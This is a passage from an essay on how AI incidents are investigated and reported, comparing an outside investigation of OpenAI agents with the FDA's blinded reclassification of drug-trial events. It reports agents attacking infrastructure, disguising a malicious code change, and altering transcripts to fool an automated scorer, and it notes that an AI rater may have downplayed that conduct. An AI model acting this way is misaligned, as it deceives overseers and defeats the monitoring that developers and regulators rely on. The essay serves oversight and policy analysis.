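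Both reports also blame the test. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 198 that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI had asked the investigators to add a question about whether the test contributed. It probably did, but what the models did still has to be reported, just as a doctor who correctly blames an overdose on a quarrel must still report the overdose. OpenAI adds that the tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This is more useful for predicting what customers will see than what the models might do inside the company under weaker safeguards.

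### Who chose the records and the questions

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI apart from free use of its models, but they agreed the seven questions with OpenAI, which also set the dates. The investigation took six days on site, and its questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigations to cover such matters, including root causes, and thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

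OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased others. They say that they stand by their conclusions, but that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders again affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

The selection of records improved during the investigation. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search resembled the drug companies' first text search. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, which it selected with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

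The investigators then checked for missing agents by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and trying to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, though parts of many transcripts were missing. The FDA's experts had no comparable check on the companies' narratives. Altered transcripts are harder to find by tracing messages, and the investigators acknowledge that they may have missed some.

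The raters were a bigger weakness. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. It often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description, and the rater did not clearly label this as deceptive. A second rater suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change.

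The investigators never caught GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they can't rule it out. They also worry that its summaries made the agents look more innocent or more impressive than they were.

### What must a developer report?

Legal definitions still require judgement. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a serious incident by its outcome, much as drug regulators define a serious event. The outcomes are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Developers who sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models agree to report such incidents within set deadlines. A definition based on outcomes is fairly easy to apply, but it can leave out near misses.

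California's law on frontier models, as passed in 2025, is meant to cover one kind of near miss. Most of the "critical safety incidents" it defines require actual harm, but one covers a model that uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. The deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

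It is unclear whether the agents' altered transcripts would count as reportable. ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception, which favours reporting. But the agents meant to fool an automated scorer, and it is debatable whether a scorer is part of a developer's monitoring. The developer decides these questions first, because nobody else knows there is anything to report.

Developers may also disclose incidents voluntarily. The Business Times reports that OpenAI promised in September to issue regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised model behaviour, and began with six. OpenAI chooses what they include. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a similar problem in automated AI research, where the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

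### What a blinded reclassification would need

Nobody appears to have published a blinded reclassification of test transcripts from several developers, like the one the FDA commissioned for antidepressants. The investigation at OpenAI came closest in its access to records, but its raters knew whose agents they were reading about.

Such a project would first need shared definitions. METR's definition of cheating is a good start, though it leaves open how to judge runs where the task's rules are vague. METR believes that the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat, so raters would need to see the instructions as well as the actions. Developers would have to supply ordinary runs along with suspicious ones, as the drug companies did with their events in 2004. Several raters would then label each run separately, and the organisers would publish how often the raters agreed.

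Hiding the developer's name would be harder than hiding a drug's. File names and internal tools can identify a company, and an experienced rater may recognise a model's style. Transcripts can also be much longer than the short narratives that the FDA's experts read. A transcript of one million tokens has roughly 750,000 words and would take a person about 50 hours to read, so 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 65,000 hours. Somebody would have to summarise them, and would make many of the decisions meant for the raters in doing so.

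AI raters could do the first reading. A model from a different developer would at least not be rating a model from its own family. Human experts could label a random sample from the complete transcripts to measure the AI rater's errors. This would still cost a lot. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services on a single incident.

Blind raters can determine what happened in a run, but not how the run should be scored. Even if they agreed on every instance of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, its time horizon could still be 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how those runs are scored. When the scoring rule is disputed, the evaluator can publish the result under each rule, as METR did.

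### The case for keeping the judgement in-house

Developers argue that fixed rules would soon be out of date. When Anthropic proposed a transparency law in 2025, it warned against rigid government standards because "evaluation methods become outdated within months" (Axios, 2025). It wanted lightweight requirements that could change as the industry agreed on better practices. That is a good reason to revise definitions often, but developers could still be required to share them. Drug companies have to share MedDRA, even though a new version comes out twice a year.

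Confidentiality is a better argument, at least for keeping some records private. METR itself thinks it very reasonable for developers to check outside reports for trade secrets. Staff also understand their own systems. At OpenAI, the investigators interviewed nine researchers in some depth and found that this helped them understand how the company had assembled the data. But trial doctors also know their patients better than any outside expert, and the FDA's experts still worked without seeing the doctors' labels.

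Company leaders disagree about how much outside judgement they need. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that AI companies would pace themselves safely, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that the companies should rely on independent evaluators. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own employees. This would solve much of the problem of incomplete records, but outsiders' ability to check the labels would depend on what the evaluators may publish. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's private data in October, but most of its best evidence did not appear in its report.
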